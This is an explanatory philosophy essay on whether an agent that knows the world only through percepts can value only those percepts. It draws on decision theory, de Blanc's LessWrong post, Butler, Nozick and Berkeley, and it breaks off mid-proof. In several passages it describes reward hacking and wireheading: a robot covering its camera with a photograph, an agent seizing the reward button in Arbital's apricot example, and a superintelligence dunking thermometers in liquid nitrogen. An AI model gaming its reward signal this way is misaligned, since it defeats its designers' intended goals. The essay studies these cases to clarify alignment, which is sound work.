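# Does an agent that knows the world only through perception value only its perceptions?

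## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. No agent takes in the whole world. People have their senses, robots have cameras and microphones, and a program has the numbers it receives as input. A common argument holds that because an agent only ever has these signals to go on, its goals must really be about the signals. If the argument is sound, no one has ever cared about another person except as a source of experiences, and no engineer can build a machine that cares about anything beyond its inputs.

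Suppose an engineer builds a robot to keep a potted plant alive. The robot can water the plant, but it learns about the plant only through a camera, whose picture is green when the plant is healthy and brown when it is dying. For weeks the robot waters the plant and the plant thrives. This behaviour doesn't show whether the robot wants a living plant or a green picture, because watering produces both. The two goals could lead to different behaviour only if the robot had another way to turn the picture green, such as hanging a photograph of a healthy plant in front of the lens.

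A case with the same structure appears in *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed and a reward signal, which a person sends by pressing a button when they see an apricot there. A capable enough agent could get the reward without an apricot. It could use an easily made fake, take over the button, change the link between the button and the signal, or seize the reward channel.

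### Percepts, states and goals

A percept is a signal that reaches the agent, such as one frame from the robot's camera. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a mathematical study of idealised agents, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) build each percept from an observation and, optionally, a reward number. If the engineer also sent the robot a score every hour, that score would be part of the percept, along with the camera frame. If a₁ is the robot's first action and e₁ is the percept that follows it, the interaction history up to time t is a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, which lists everything the robot has done and received, in order.

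The world state is how things are outside the agent's signals, whether or not the agent can detect them. Rot in the plant's roots is part of the world state even while the leaves look fine on camera. In Arbital's notation, the next environment Eₜ₊₁ depends on the current environment Eₜ and the agent's action, and the percept Sₜ is a function of Eₜ. Many different environments can produce the same percept. For example, a living fern, a plastic fern and a good photograph of a fern may all give the robot the same camera frame.

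A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility weights those numbers by how probable each outcome is under each available action, and picks the action with the highest total. Much of the difficulty is over what counts as an outcome. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) describes orthodox decision theory as assigning utilities to states of the world. Wyeth and Hutter assign them to interaction histories instead. They also quote a much narrower proposal, the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward signals). Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives.

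So the living plant can be an input to the utility function under the orthodox definition but not under the other two, and this follows from the definitions alone. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, made this complaint about a modified version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The modified version replaced a sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole sequence of actions and observations, and Mennen objected that the function "still only takes what the agent can see". Such definitions are useful in proofs but are poor evidence about what a goal can be.

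A goal is what an agent selects its actions to bring about, and the object of value is what has to be so for the goal to succeed. A percept-based goal succeeds or fails depending only on which percepts the agent receives. A state-based goal succeeds or fails depending on the world state. Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the robot predicts that if it waters the plant, there is a nine in ten chance that the plant will survive the month, and that the picture will be green exactly if the plant survives. If it hangs up the photograph and stops watering, the picture will certainly be green and the plant will certainly die. Score success as 1 and failure as 0:

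| Action | Expected score, goal "green picture" | Expected score, goal "living plant" |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hang up the photograph | 1 | 0 |

The robot has the same camera and the same beliefs in both columns. The columns differ only in what the robot scores, and that difference changes its choice. Defenders of the argument reply that the robot in the right-hand column is impossible, because a robot can only score what it has, and it does not have the plant.

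That reply depends on the relation between the object of value and epistemic access, which is the route by which an agent gets evidence about something. The camera is the robot's epistemic access to the plant. A mother who learns from a text message that her son's plane has landed has epistemic access to the landing through her phone, and most people would say she cares about the landing, not the phone. Someone who accepts the argument has to say that most people are wrong about her, or at least speaking loosely.

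### The argument step by step

The clearest short statement of the argument comes from an opponent. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls a utility function "perception-determined" if it depends only on the perceptual signals that a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is de Blanc's example of such a function, and the number of living humans is a non-example. The argument that all utility functions must be of this kind takes only a couple of sentences in the post. Written out in full, with two steps that de Blanc leaves implicit, it goes like this:

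1. An agent's state of mind screens off the outside world from its decisions.
2. (Implicit) Whatever screens off the world from an agent's decisions is also all that the agent's utility function can take as input.
3. So the input to the utility function is a state of mind and never a state of the world.
4. (Implicit) The state of mind in question is the one that the agent expects to be in after acting.
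5. Therefore an agent choosing between outcomes can judge only between the experiences it anticipates, and not between external consequences.

In probability theory, one thing "screens off" a second from a third if, once we know the first, learning about the second doesn't help us predict the third any better. It is hard to dispute that the robot's mind screens off the world from its decision, or in symbols, that P(decision | mind, world) = P(decision | mind). Imagine two rooms, one with a living plant and one with a dead plant behind a photograph that somebody else put there, and suppose that the robot's memory, program and camera image are the same in both. The robot will do the same thing in both rooms, or if it doesn't, the difference between the plants can't be the reason. If the argument fails, it fails at a later step. De Blanc puts the failure at the implicit fourth step, where the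 argument switches from the mind doing the calculation to the future mind that the calculation is about.

The argument can also begin with an older, more ambitious claim about perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense data*, some philosophers have held that whenever a person perceives anything, there exist sense data that have the qualities the person seems to perceive. If a green tomato looks red because of an illusion, the sense datum is red, and a person who hallucinates a tomato has a tomato-like sense datum with no tomato present. Direct realists reject this and hold that in perception we are directly aware of physical things and nothing else. Refuting sense data would not refute the argument about goals, because screening off requires only that the world affect decisions through the mind, which a direct realist can accept.

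A more serious difficulty is that the argument begins with signals, in De Blanc's definition, then moves to states of mind, and ends with a conclusion about experiences. Tomasik, a writer on animal and machine suffering, shows that these can differ with the example of an animal that feels relief when it comes to believe that it is safe from predators, although the raw input to its senses has not changed. An agent that aimed at such relief would be aiming at a belief. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes a program that chooses whichever action leads it to expect the highest result from its own utility calculation. Such a program might arrange to believe falsely that the world is in a good state. Similarly, our robot could value its own belief that the plant is alive. Defenders of the argument seldom say whether they think the robot values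 the picture or the belief, but on both readings it does not value the plant itself.

### Psychological, computational and semantic versions

**The psychological version** is the claim that human beings want only experiences. The best-known related view is psychological hedonism, which Sumner (1996), a philosopher of welfare, describes as a causal theory of motivation on which all intentional action is ultimately an attempt to seek pleasure and avoid pain. Sumner separates it from ethical hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only good. Similarly, someone could think that only experience is worth having and still admit that people want many other things.

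Willing self-sacrifice looks like an obvious problem for the psychological version. De Blanc imagines the standard answer, that people who die for others expect a final burst of satisfaction large enough to outweigh the rest of their lives, and finds it psychologically unrealistic. A commenter under de Blanc's post gives a harder case, in which your best friend is deathly ill and you must choose between two pills. Pill A will cure him but leave you convinced for life that he died. Pill B will let him die but leave you convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. You would expect much better experiences from Pill B, but the commenter presumes that you would choose Pill A.

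Another commenter offers what they call a mild defence of the argument, that people who claim to be willing to die for others are enjoying, at that moment, a flattering picture of their own character. This would also explain the choice of Pill A. But the argument was supposed to show that agents judge between the experiences they anticipate, and this defence relies instead on a pleasure felt at the moment of choice. It also doesn't explain why the thought of saving the friend would be the pleasant one if the agent doesn't value the friend himself.

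**The computational version** is about programs rather than pleasure, and holds that a program can evaluate only its inputs. Tim Tyler, an essayist on machine intelligence, put it forward in the comments on de Blanc's post. He proposes to treat an agent's knowledge of its own internal state as the output of internal sensors. A utility function can then take only sense data as input, because "that is the only thing that any agent ever has access to". This includes a utility function over states of the world, he argues, since the agent must reconstruct the state of the world from its percepts before it can apply the function. The whole procedure computes a number from percepts, so Tyler concludes that the world-determined utility functions an agent can actually calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones.

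Two years later Curt Welch pressed the same thought harder in *Learning What to Value* (2011), a Usenet discussion that Tyler had opened about a paper of that name by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent considers possible outcomes r, gives each a utility U(r), and weights it by the probability P(r | h) of that outcome given the interaction history h. Welch points out that one can add up the products over all outcomes and call the result a new function:

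Q(h) = Σᵣ U(r) · P(r | h)

Q takes a history h and returns a number, with the outcomes already summed over. "All the robot really knows is the sensory sequence," Welch writes, concluding that talk of outcomes beyond the sequence only adds complexity. The algebra is right, and Welch notes that Q is what Dewey calls expected utility. Whether the agent's goal is therefore about h is a separate question, because the sum uses U, which is defined over outcomes.

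Welch's second argument is about hardware. Any machine that maximises an expected value must contain a part that calculates the value, so it can be regarded as two machines, one that computes a number and another that chooses actions to make the number large. A clever enough machine will see that it could tamper with the part that computes the number. Such tampering is called wireheading, which means producing the signal of success directly instead of achieving the success it stands for. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares 2015) attacks the similar argument that a robot that seems to collect stamps is merely maximising an internal stamp counter.

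Tyler is more moderate than his comment on de Blanc suggests. In the exchange with Welch, he denies that all such machines would wirehead, and calls it "pretty conventional" to assign utilities to outcomes in the universe even though an agent's senses sample only a tiny fraction of it. In *The Wirehead Problem*, he imagines a superintelligence told to cool the planet, which finds that it can best lower its thermometer readings by dunking the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Tyler calls it a non-trivial problem to tell the machine to lower the temperature and not the readings, and thinks a solution would require giving it a sophisticated understanding of what temperature is and how people measure it. He thus treats this as a difficult engineering task, but it would be an impossible one if a utility function could concern only sense data.

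**The semantic version** holds that a system fed only with signals can represent only signals. It goes deeper than the computational version, because Tyler's talk of reconstructing the world from percepts already grants that the agent can represent a world. Full defences are hard to find in these exchanges, but Welch comes close in a passing remark that an outcome has either happened, "as defined by the observations", or it hasn't. If observations define the outcome, then for the robot "the plant is alive" can mean only that pictures of a certain kind have arrived or will arrive, so an engineer who tries to give the robot the goal of a living plant will instead give it the goal of a green picture.

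Evidence against one of these versions need not count against the others. Even if everyone would choose Pill A, someone could still maintain that people can refer to things in a way no program can. A theory of meaning on which programs can represent plants would not show that any person has ever wanted anything except a pleasant experience.

### Why one counterexample is enough

All three versions are claims of necessity. De Blanc writes that an agent "can only" judge between anticipated experiences, and Tyler writes that utility functions "can only" accept sense data. The conclusion is supposed to follow from having percepts at all, rather than from a survey of agents, so it must hold for every agent that has them (for every human being, in the psychological version). A single agent that learns about the world only through percepts but has a state-based goal would refute it, even if that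 agent were rare, expensive or unintelligent.

Suppose a robot that waters a plant could hang a photograph of a greener plant in front of its camera. The robot is a counterexample to the argument if it correctly predicts that the photograph would give it a greener picture, could hang it up with no downside, and waters the plant anyway. A robot that keeps watering only because it never thought of the photograph isn't evidence either way. If someone else swaps in a plastic plant and the robot waters it for a year, that doesn't support the argument either, because the robot may have been trying to keep a plant alive the whole time without knowing about the swap.

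Refuting the "must" claim would not refute some weaker claims. One commenter under de Blanc's post observes that a utility function could coherently count just the paperclips an agent perceives in its field of vision, and agents of that kind are surely possible. Another commenter expects the first reasonably intelligent machines to work on perception-determined lines "for engineering reasons", because they are so much easier to build that way. One robot that cared about its plant would not disprove that forecast. Arbital warns that an agent trained on a reward button may come to want the reward and not the apricot. If our robot's engineer had trained it by rewarding green pictures, it might well end up wanting green pictures, but the cause would be its training, not the fact that it sees through a camera.

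## Philosophical analysis of the step from access to value

We can easily describe a robot that waters its plant even though it foresees that another plan would produce a greener picture. Before acting, the robot forecasts three things for each plan open to it: the state of the plant in a month, the picture the camera will then be sending, and what the robot will then believe about the plant. For simplicity, suppose that the forecasts are certain to be right and that the robot can erase its own memories.

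| Plan | Plant | Picture | Robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | alive | green | alive |
| Hang up the photograph | dead | green | dead |
| Hang up the photograph, then erase the memory of doing so | dead | green | alive |
| Send the plant to a good greenhouse, leave a dead one in its place, then erase the memory | alive | brown | dead |

The robot scores each forecast by some rule and carries out the plan with the highest score. An engineer could write a rule that reads only the "plant" column. With that rule the robot would water the plant. If the tap ran dry, it would choose the greenhouse, even though it predicts that it would then see a brown picture and believe its plant was dead. A rule that reads only the "picture" column gives the first three plans the same score, and a rule that reads only the "belief" column gives the same score to watering, the photograph and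 the erased memory. All these robots have the same camera, and each robot's mind screens off the plant from its decision. The robot that reads the plant column therefore satisfies the premise about screening off, but the conclusion is false of it.

*The Domain of Your Utility Function* makes the same point with two diagrams of a person calculating expected utility. In both, a large box represents the person's mind at the moment of choice and contains the futures that each plan might lead to. Each future contains a smaller box, which represents the person's extrapolated mind. In the first diagram, the person scores each future by how much pleasure and pain the extrapolated mind would feel. In the second, the person can use any feature of the futures, such as how many people exist or how many of them have ice cream cones. The resulting preferences still obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms,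 the standard consistency conditions for maximising expected utility. De Blanc concludes that the argument confuses the large box with the small ones. The inputs to the calculation must be in the mind that is calculating, but they don't have to come from the person's predicted future mind.

One commenter called the refutation trivial, because anyone who holds that utility functions take only percepts has already ruled out the second diagram. That would be a fair reply to an attack on a definition, but de Blanc is attacking an argument that is supposed to show that no other definition is possible. Another commenter remarked that the first diagram loses no generality, because the utility function could take the percepts received so far and do the forecasting itself. This is true, but the function's inputs are then past percepts, and it can rank the greenhouse plan first based on what they indicate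 about the plant. It no longer follows that the agent cares which percepts it receives next.

The objection that the "plant" column is only an entry in the robot's memory, and not a plant, applies equally to the other two columns, which are also in its memory. When the robot chooses, next month's picture hasn't arrived, and the robot has no more access to it than to the plant's roots. It has only a forecast of each. If an agent could value only what it already has, it could not value its future percepts either, and the claim that agents judge between anticipated experiences would fail along with the claim that they judge between states of the world. The agent could value only its present state of mind, which its choice can't change.

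### Owning a desire and wanting something for oneself

Joseph Butler addressed this confusion in 1726, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He considers someone who argues that every affection must be a kind of self-love, because a man's affections are his own and so is the pleasure of gratifying them. Butler replies that if we talk like that, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love", and we will need new words for the plain difference between a man who coolly does what is to his advantage and one who ruins himself for revenge or to save a friend. Both act on an inclination of their own, but only the first has an inclination towards his own good.

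The phrase "my desire" can mean either a desire that I have or a desire for something for myself. According to lecture notes from MIT, egoism would be uninteresting if it were only a thesis about the location of desires, and the interesting thesis is about their content. Feinberg (1978) gives the logical reason in *Psychological Egoism*. It is a tautology that my voluntary actions come from my own motives, and we can't learn from a tautology what those motives aim at. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1930 that "it is true that all impulses belong to a self", but that it doesn't follow that their object is that self's happiness (quoted in May 2011, *Psychological Egoism*).

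De Blanc's reconstruction of the argument about percepts takes the same step from a more technical premise, that an agent's mind screens off the world from its decisions. This premise locates the causes of a decision, but it doesn't determine what the agent values, just as Butler's remark that every affection is a man's own doesn't determine what the affection is for. In the table above, the rule that reads the plant column and the rule that reads the picture column are both stored in the robot, though one is about the plant and the other is about the picture.

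None of this has much to do with kindness, although the literature is mostly about altruism. Butler's avenger wants something outside himself as much as the loyal friend does. Feinberg thinks that people have sacrificed themselves to harm others about as often as to help them. May borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral and might provide for it in his will. He would be dead by then and experience none of it, and no one's welfare is at stake.

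The tea party also shows that the word "satisfaction" is ambiguous. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, while a person is satisfied when they feel gratified. Williams distinguished between "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". An argument that everyone always pursues their own satisfaction usually seems plausible because it is read in the first sense, but its conclusion relies on the second. Either kind of satisfaction can occur without the other. The madman's desire may be fulfilled when he can no longer feel anything, and Feinberg mentions the more common case of people who get exactly what they wanted and are bitterly disappointed. In the other direction, the robot that hangs up the photograph and erases the memory ends up believing that its plant is alive when it is dead.

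Butler distinguished two ways benevolence can be gratified. He thought that as a virtue, it is gratified when we know that we are trying to help. As a natural affection, it is gratified by "the actual accomplishment of this endeavor", which requires that the other person end up better off. An agent could have either goal, or both. The fact that we need consciousness to pursue the second goal doesn't show that only the first is possible, so anyone who claims this needs another reason.

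Even if people always felt pleasure when they got what they wanted, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure was what they wanted. Feinberg borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, though nobody infers that burning coal is the purpose of the voyage.

Butler also had a more ambitious argument, meant to show that psychological hedonism is false and not merely unproved. We enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone, and he thought this could only be because we have an appetite for one and not the other. The pleasure would then presuppose a desire for something other than pleasure. Broad was too generous in thinking that Butler had killed the theory so thoroughly that modern readers might find him flogging dead horses. Some pleasures, such as the unexpected warmth of the sun on one's face, need no prior desire. Where there is a prior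 desire, it might be a desire for food as a means to the pleasure of eating. As May explains, psychological egoists deny only that we want external things ultimately, for their own sake.

Feinberg's treatment of a story about Abraham Lincoln has a similar gap. Lincoln is said to have stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of a slough, and then to have insisted that he did it selfishly, because the thought of the distressed sow would have ruined his peace of mind all day. Feinberg answers that a man who cared nothing for the pigs would have had no peace of mind to lose. That may be true, but a car alarm can also ruin our afternoon when we don't care about the car. Whether Lincoln's distress was like that depends on what he would have done if he could have forgotten the pigs immediately without giving anything up, which the story doesn't include.

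Feinberg's last argument is a regress. If people desire only satisfaction, it must be the satisfaction of their desires, which are themselves desires for satisfaction, and so on without end. This argument works against a hedonist who defines pleasure as the feeling of having got what one wanted, provided that the feeling has no other source, but not against one who defines it as a pleasant sensation, which a drug might supply directly. The second hedonist's theory is coherent, and Feinberg replies only that it doesn't fit the facts. He finds it incredible, for instance, that the soldiers at Stalingrad who set fire to themselves and threw themselves at German tanks were after pleasant sensations. He also concedes that a cynic who suspects self-deception behind every generous act makes no logical mistake and only lacks the evidence for so sweeping a claim. The psychological version of the argument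 therefore remains possible as an empirical hypothesis about people, but the fact that people have senses doesn't support it.

### The same reasoning applied to belief

The premise about screening off applies to beliefs as well as decisions. If the same percepts had reached a woman and left her mind in the same state, she would believe the same things about dinosaurs whether or not dinosaurs had ever existed. So if screening off means that she can value only her own states of mind, it ought to mean that she can have beliefs only about them too. Her belief that dinosaurs once lived would be about pictures in books. Her belief that her brother has a toothache would be about the grimace she sees, and her belief that she ate breakfast would be about a present memory.

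Anyone who accepts all this can no longer rely on the original argument, because the claim that "an agent's mind screens off the outside world from its decisions" is itself a belief about agents, minds and an outside world. When Tyler writes about the only thing that any agent ever has access to, he means to include agents that have never sent him a signal.

A defender of the step would have to say that beliefs can be about the world while desires can't. This position is coherent, but it requires a relevant difference between the two, and access can't be that difference because both rely on the same percepts. It is also hard to see what could stop an agent from desiring something it can have beliefs about. Someone who can believe that the plant will live, and can also believe that it will die, seems to have everything needed to prefer one outcome. A commenter under de Blanc's post similarly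 argues that if you can believe something might be the case, you can have preferences about it, whether or not you will ever experience it.

George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher who denied that matter exists, used a very similar argument about conceiving. *Berkeley's Master Argument* (Wreen, 2024) sets it out from his two main works. Berkeley offers to give up his position if the reader can even conceive of an object existing outside every mind. The reader imagines trees in a park with nobody there to perceive them. Berkeley replies that the reader is thinking of those trees the whole time. To succeed, the reader would have to conceive of a thing that nobody conceives of, which is a contradiction.

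Wreen first shows that the reasoning proves too much. It doesn't depend on any special feature of trees, so it also applies to natural numbers, but there are infinitely many numbers that no one will ever think of. It applies to other people's minds too, which would then be unable to exist unless I was conceiving of them. It even applies to me, so I would exist because I conceive of myself, though it seems I would have to exist first.

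According to Wreen, the fault is an equivocation. "I conceive of a stone that nobody ever conceives of" may mean that I form the general concept of a stone nobody conceives of, which is possible. Or it may mean that I pick out a particular stone and conceive of it although nobody does, which is as impossible as riding a horse that nobody ever rides. Berkeley has proved only that we can't give an example of a thing of which no one ever gives an example. The argument about goals likewise shows only that whatever I value, I value by using my mind. This is true both of a person who wants only pleasant feelings and of a person who wants a forest she will never visit to survive.

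The Australian philosopher David Stove thought that reasoning of this kind was widespread. In 1985 he ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world, with half the marks for badness and half for popularity among philosophers (Franklin 2002, *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*). He awarded himself the prize for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our own forms of perception and understanding, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove parodied this by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions of being eaten, and therefore cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Another philosopher, Alan Olding, shortened the argument to "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

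Franklin uses the example of a calculator to help locate the mistake, which parody doesn't do. When someone types in 2 + 2, the circuits cause the display to show 4, and in principle the whole process could be described in terms of circuits. Arithmetic is still part of the explanation, because the makers arranged the circuits so that the display would follow the laws of arithmetic. Likewise, an entry in the robot's memory causes it to fetch the watering can. If the robot is well made, the entry is there because the plant is dry, and an account that left out the plant wouldn't explain why the robot waters on some days and not on others.

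Franklin also grants that a real problem remains. Perceptual experience depends on what goes on inside the head, "whether the head is human or robotic", and none of the usual accounts of how we get from there to the world satisfies him. Some philosophers deny that we were ever confined to our experience, others appeal to God, and others infer the external world as the best explanation of experience without being able to say what makes an explanation best. Franklin thinks Stove's argument was so bad because it replaced the question of how we get from experience to the world with the claim that we can't. The corresponding question for goals is how a signal comes to stand for something distant, which theories of representation try to answer.

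Franklin distinguishes Stove's target from classical scepticism, which rests on a more serious argument, that nothing in experience separates the true from the false. This argument doesn't extend to goals, because a robot that can't tell a living plant from a perfect fake can still want one and not the other. The table at the start of this section contains an example. In a month, the robot won't be able to tell whether it watered the plant or hung up the photograph and had its memory erased, since either way it will see a green picture and believe the plant is alive. But it chooses between the two plans now, when it can tell them apart.

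### The experience machine, the forgotten killing and the two pills

The argument so far has relied mostly on the robot, which can't show what human beings are like. Several thought experiments are meant to do that. In the most famous, from *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be writing a great novel or getting to know a new friend while you were floating in a tank, wired to the machine. You can choose your experiences in advance, and Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. He expects that we would refuse, and infers that something matters to us besides experience. His explanation, which the Rotman Institute of Philosophy quotes, follows the same order as Butler's. We want the experience of doing certain things only because we first want to do them.

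*What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Some take it to be about what makes a life go well. For the present question, it matters only as evidence about what people want, and that evidence is hard to interpret. A person might refuse the machine because machines break down or because they are attached to the life they already have. Later surveys have tried to measure how much of the refusal is due to such reasons.

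Nozick's sequel to the experience machine suggests a better test. According to a *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, he goes on to imagine a "result machine", which gives us the experiences, makes us into the sort of person we want to be, and produces the appropriate effects in the world. Nozick thinks we would refuse this too, because we want to live our lives ourselves. But suppose you have to enter one of the two machines, and life will feel the same in both. In the experience machine, you will seem to cure a disease. In the result machine, you will also seem to cure it, and sick people will recover. Fear of machinery and attachment to your present life apply equally to both machines, so they can't explain a preference between them. If you prefer the result machine even slightly, you want something besides your percepts.

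A commenter under de Blanc's post asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you could then be drugged or hypnotised so that you would never remember it or find out. The commenter expects people whose utility functions are perception-determined to say yes and everyone else to say no. But you would have to live through the killing before forgetting it, and most people would find that bad enough to outweigh the $100. Another commenter knows many people who would probably say yes to $100,000, depending on the victim. Refusing $100 is therefore compatible with caring only about experiences.

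The choice between the two pills avoids this defect. Pill A, which saves your friend but leaves you believing he is dead, corresponds to the greenhouse plan in the table. Pill B, which lets him die but leaves you believing he is alive, corresponds to the photograph and the erased memory. Anyone who chooses Pill A is choosing the option they expect to give them worse experiences.

Defenders have several replies to cases of this sort. One commenter would refuse the $100 because the offer is suspicious, since making the consequences of a murder go away ought to cost at least a few thousand dollars. Suspicion is a rival explanation because it accounts for the refusal without assuming any concern for the victim. The person who proposed the case answered that they would normally specify that there are no other consequences. That removes the reason for distrust, though some readers may still feel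 it. Distrust is a weaker reply to the case of the pills, because the same person offers both.

Anticipated guilt is also a rival explanation. As another commenter points out, someone who lets others die might feel guilty for the rest of their life, and might prefer a quick death. If that were the whole motive, they should be willing to let the others die once they had a reliable cure for guilt. The hypnosis in the killing case is such a cure. So is Pill B, because anyone who takes it will believe that the friend is well, whereas Pill A leads to a lifetime of mourning. A defender therefore can't use guilt to explain why someone would choose Pill A.

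A third suggestion is that people irrationally treat another person's brain as their own, and so count the pleasure of those they save towards their own future pleasure. May discusses a similar academic theory, that we blur the boundary between ourselves and those we feel for, and doubts it because our helping behaviour shows no sign of such confusion. A simpler problem is that if the calculation includes another person's pleasure, it includes something outside the agent's percepts, even if the agent mistakes that pleasure for its own.

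The remaining defence is that people who choose Pill A are enjoying a flattering thought about themselves when they choose. This could mean two things. The first is that the thought of saving the friend is pleasant, and that its pleasantness moves the person to act. Sidgwick allows for this in his account of psychological hedonism in *Methods of Ethics*, since the pleasures that determine the will may be "actual or prospective", and this one would be actual. But the thought is still about the friend's recovery. Even if its pleasantness explains how the desire moves the person to act, what the person desires is still the friend's recovery.

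Alternatively, it may mean that the person is trying to get the pleasant thought. That is a substantive claim, and we can test it by adding a Pill C. For one minute, Pill C makes you believe that you have given your friend Pill A, and you feel proud. After that, everything goes as it would with Pill B, and your friend dies. Someone who wanted the pleasant thought should prefer C to A, because C provides the thought and then a happier life. If the defender predicts that people would choose C, we have a real disagreement about human beings. If the defender replies that people would refuse C, because knowing what it does would spoil the thought, then the pleasure tracks the friend's prospects in every variation we can invent. In that case the theory only redescribes the case, since it predicts the same choices we would expect from someone who wants the friend to live.

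A broad enough notion of self-interest gives the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of egoism, some theories identify a person's self-interest with the satisfaction of their desires, though most plausibly only their self-regarding desires, which don't include a desire for the welfare of others. If we drop that restriction, choosing Pill A becomes self-interested by definition, as does every other possible choice.

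### What hedonists about welfare and phenomenalists can still maintain

A hedonist about welfare, who thinks that only experiences make a person's life go better or worse for that person, can agree with all of the above. They will say that Pill A is bad for you and that you might choose it anyway, out of love. They also have arguments that don't depend on screening off. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a seriously ill stranger and very much want her to recover. You never meet again, and years later, unknown to you, she does recover. It seems strange to say that this makes your life go better, and the hedonist can explain that it doesn't because your experience hasn't changed. Whether or not this argument about welfare succeeds, it relies on the premise that you wanted the stranger to recover and that your desire was fulfilled without your knowledge.

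Hedonists about welfare even have a reason to hope that people want things other than pleasure. Feinberg describes a man, Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport or other people, and cares only about his own happiness. Jones is unlikely to be happy, because most happiness comes to people who are busy with something else. If that is right, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good may do best to acquire desires for other things.

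The phenomenalist's challenge is deeper because it concerns what a plant is. Berkeley again gives an early version in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*. He writes that to say the table in his study exists when he is out means "that if I was in my study I might perceive it", or else that another mind is perceiving it now. John Stuart Mill later called matter a permanent possibility of sensation, and in the twentieth century A. J. Ayer held that we can translate statements about material things into statements about sense data. If they are right, a living plant is nothing more than percepts, and a defender of the argument may feel vindicated.

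On a phenomenalist analysis, "the plant is alive" stands for an enormous collection of conditional statements about percepts, most of which nobody will ever have. If observers looked at the plant from the other side, they would see green leaves; if they dug up the roots, they would find them firm and white; and if they removed anything hanging in front of the camera, its picture would still be green. Hanging a photograph of a healthy plant there makes one statement about the camera's picture true but leaves nearly all the others false. A phenomenalist robot that wanted a living plant would therefore have as much reason as any other robot not to use the photograph.

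Its goal would not be percept-based either, because these conditionals concern what the robot would receive if it did things it may never do, as well as what other observers would receive. Even if a device rewrote everything the robot saw for the rest of its existence, it would still be true that the robot would see a dead plant if someone switched the device off. Welch's remark that the observations define the outcome is much stronger than phenomenalism if he means the observations that the robot actually makes.

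Phenomenalists have to give up the distinction other people make between a living plant and a dead one that no possible observation could reveal to be dead. They would have to say that the second plant was also alive, and that a robot that wanted a living plant had got one. A photograph taped over a lens doesn't create such a case, because anyone who walked round to the other side would see the plant.

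## What mathematics allows a goal to be about

The computational version of the argument is that a program can evaluate only its inputs. We can check most of it with algebra, and we don't need a theory of what plants are.

The usual starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that ranks gambles, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that a tiny change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it either. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are, so they can be pictures,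 records of a robot's whole career, or plants. It doesn't show that a machine can represent a plant, so it doesn't address the semantic version.

AI researchers have used all three kinds of outcome. A reinforcement learner that adds up the reward numbers it receives has a percept-based goal, because it values a high total regardless of what produced the numbers.

In the paper that Tyler and Welch were discussing, Daniel Dewey describes an alternative that he calls an observation-utility maximiser. Its designer writes a utility function that takes an entire interaction history h′ and returns a number. Given the history so far, h, the agent picks the action a that maximises

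Σ U(h′) · P(h′ | h, a)

where the sum runs over all the complete histories that could follow. Such a function can already do something that a percept-based one can't. It can give 1 to a history in which the robot waters the plant and receives green pictures, and 0 to a history in which it hangs up a photograph and receives exactly the same pictures.

Dewey's form can fit any agent. For example, a robot that only spins on the spot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it spins at every step and 0 to all others. So we learn nothing about an agent's goals from the fact that it can be described as maximising a function of its history.

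State-based utility functions are standard in planning under uncertainty. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions when the state of the environment is hidden. They used the partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which rewards depend on the hidden state. The agent receives noisy observations and updates its probabilities for the possible states after each one. An engineer who uses this model for the plant robot can make the reward depend on the plant's health and let the robot infer that health from the pictures.

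### Translating a state-based goal into a history-based one

Tyler's reply is that such a robot must still reconstruct the plant's condition from its history before scoring it. In its strongest form, the reply is that for any state-based utility function U that an agent can use, there is a history-based function u that leads to exactly the same behaviour. To get u, we take the average value of U given the history:

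u(h) = E[U | h] = Σ_w P(w | h) · U(w)

Here w stands for a possible final state of the world and h for a complete history. Let π be the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks each action given the history so far. The proof that u and U have the same expected value under every policy takes four lines:

E_π[u] = Σ_h P_π(h) · u(h)

= Σ_h P_π(h) · Σ_w P(w | h) · U(w)

= Σ_h Σ_w P_π(h, w) · U(w)

= E_π[U]

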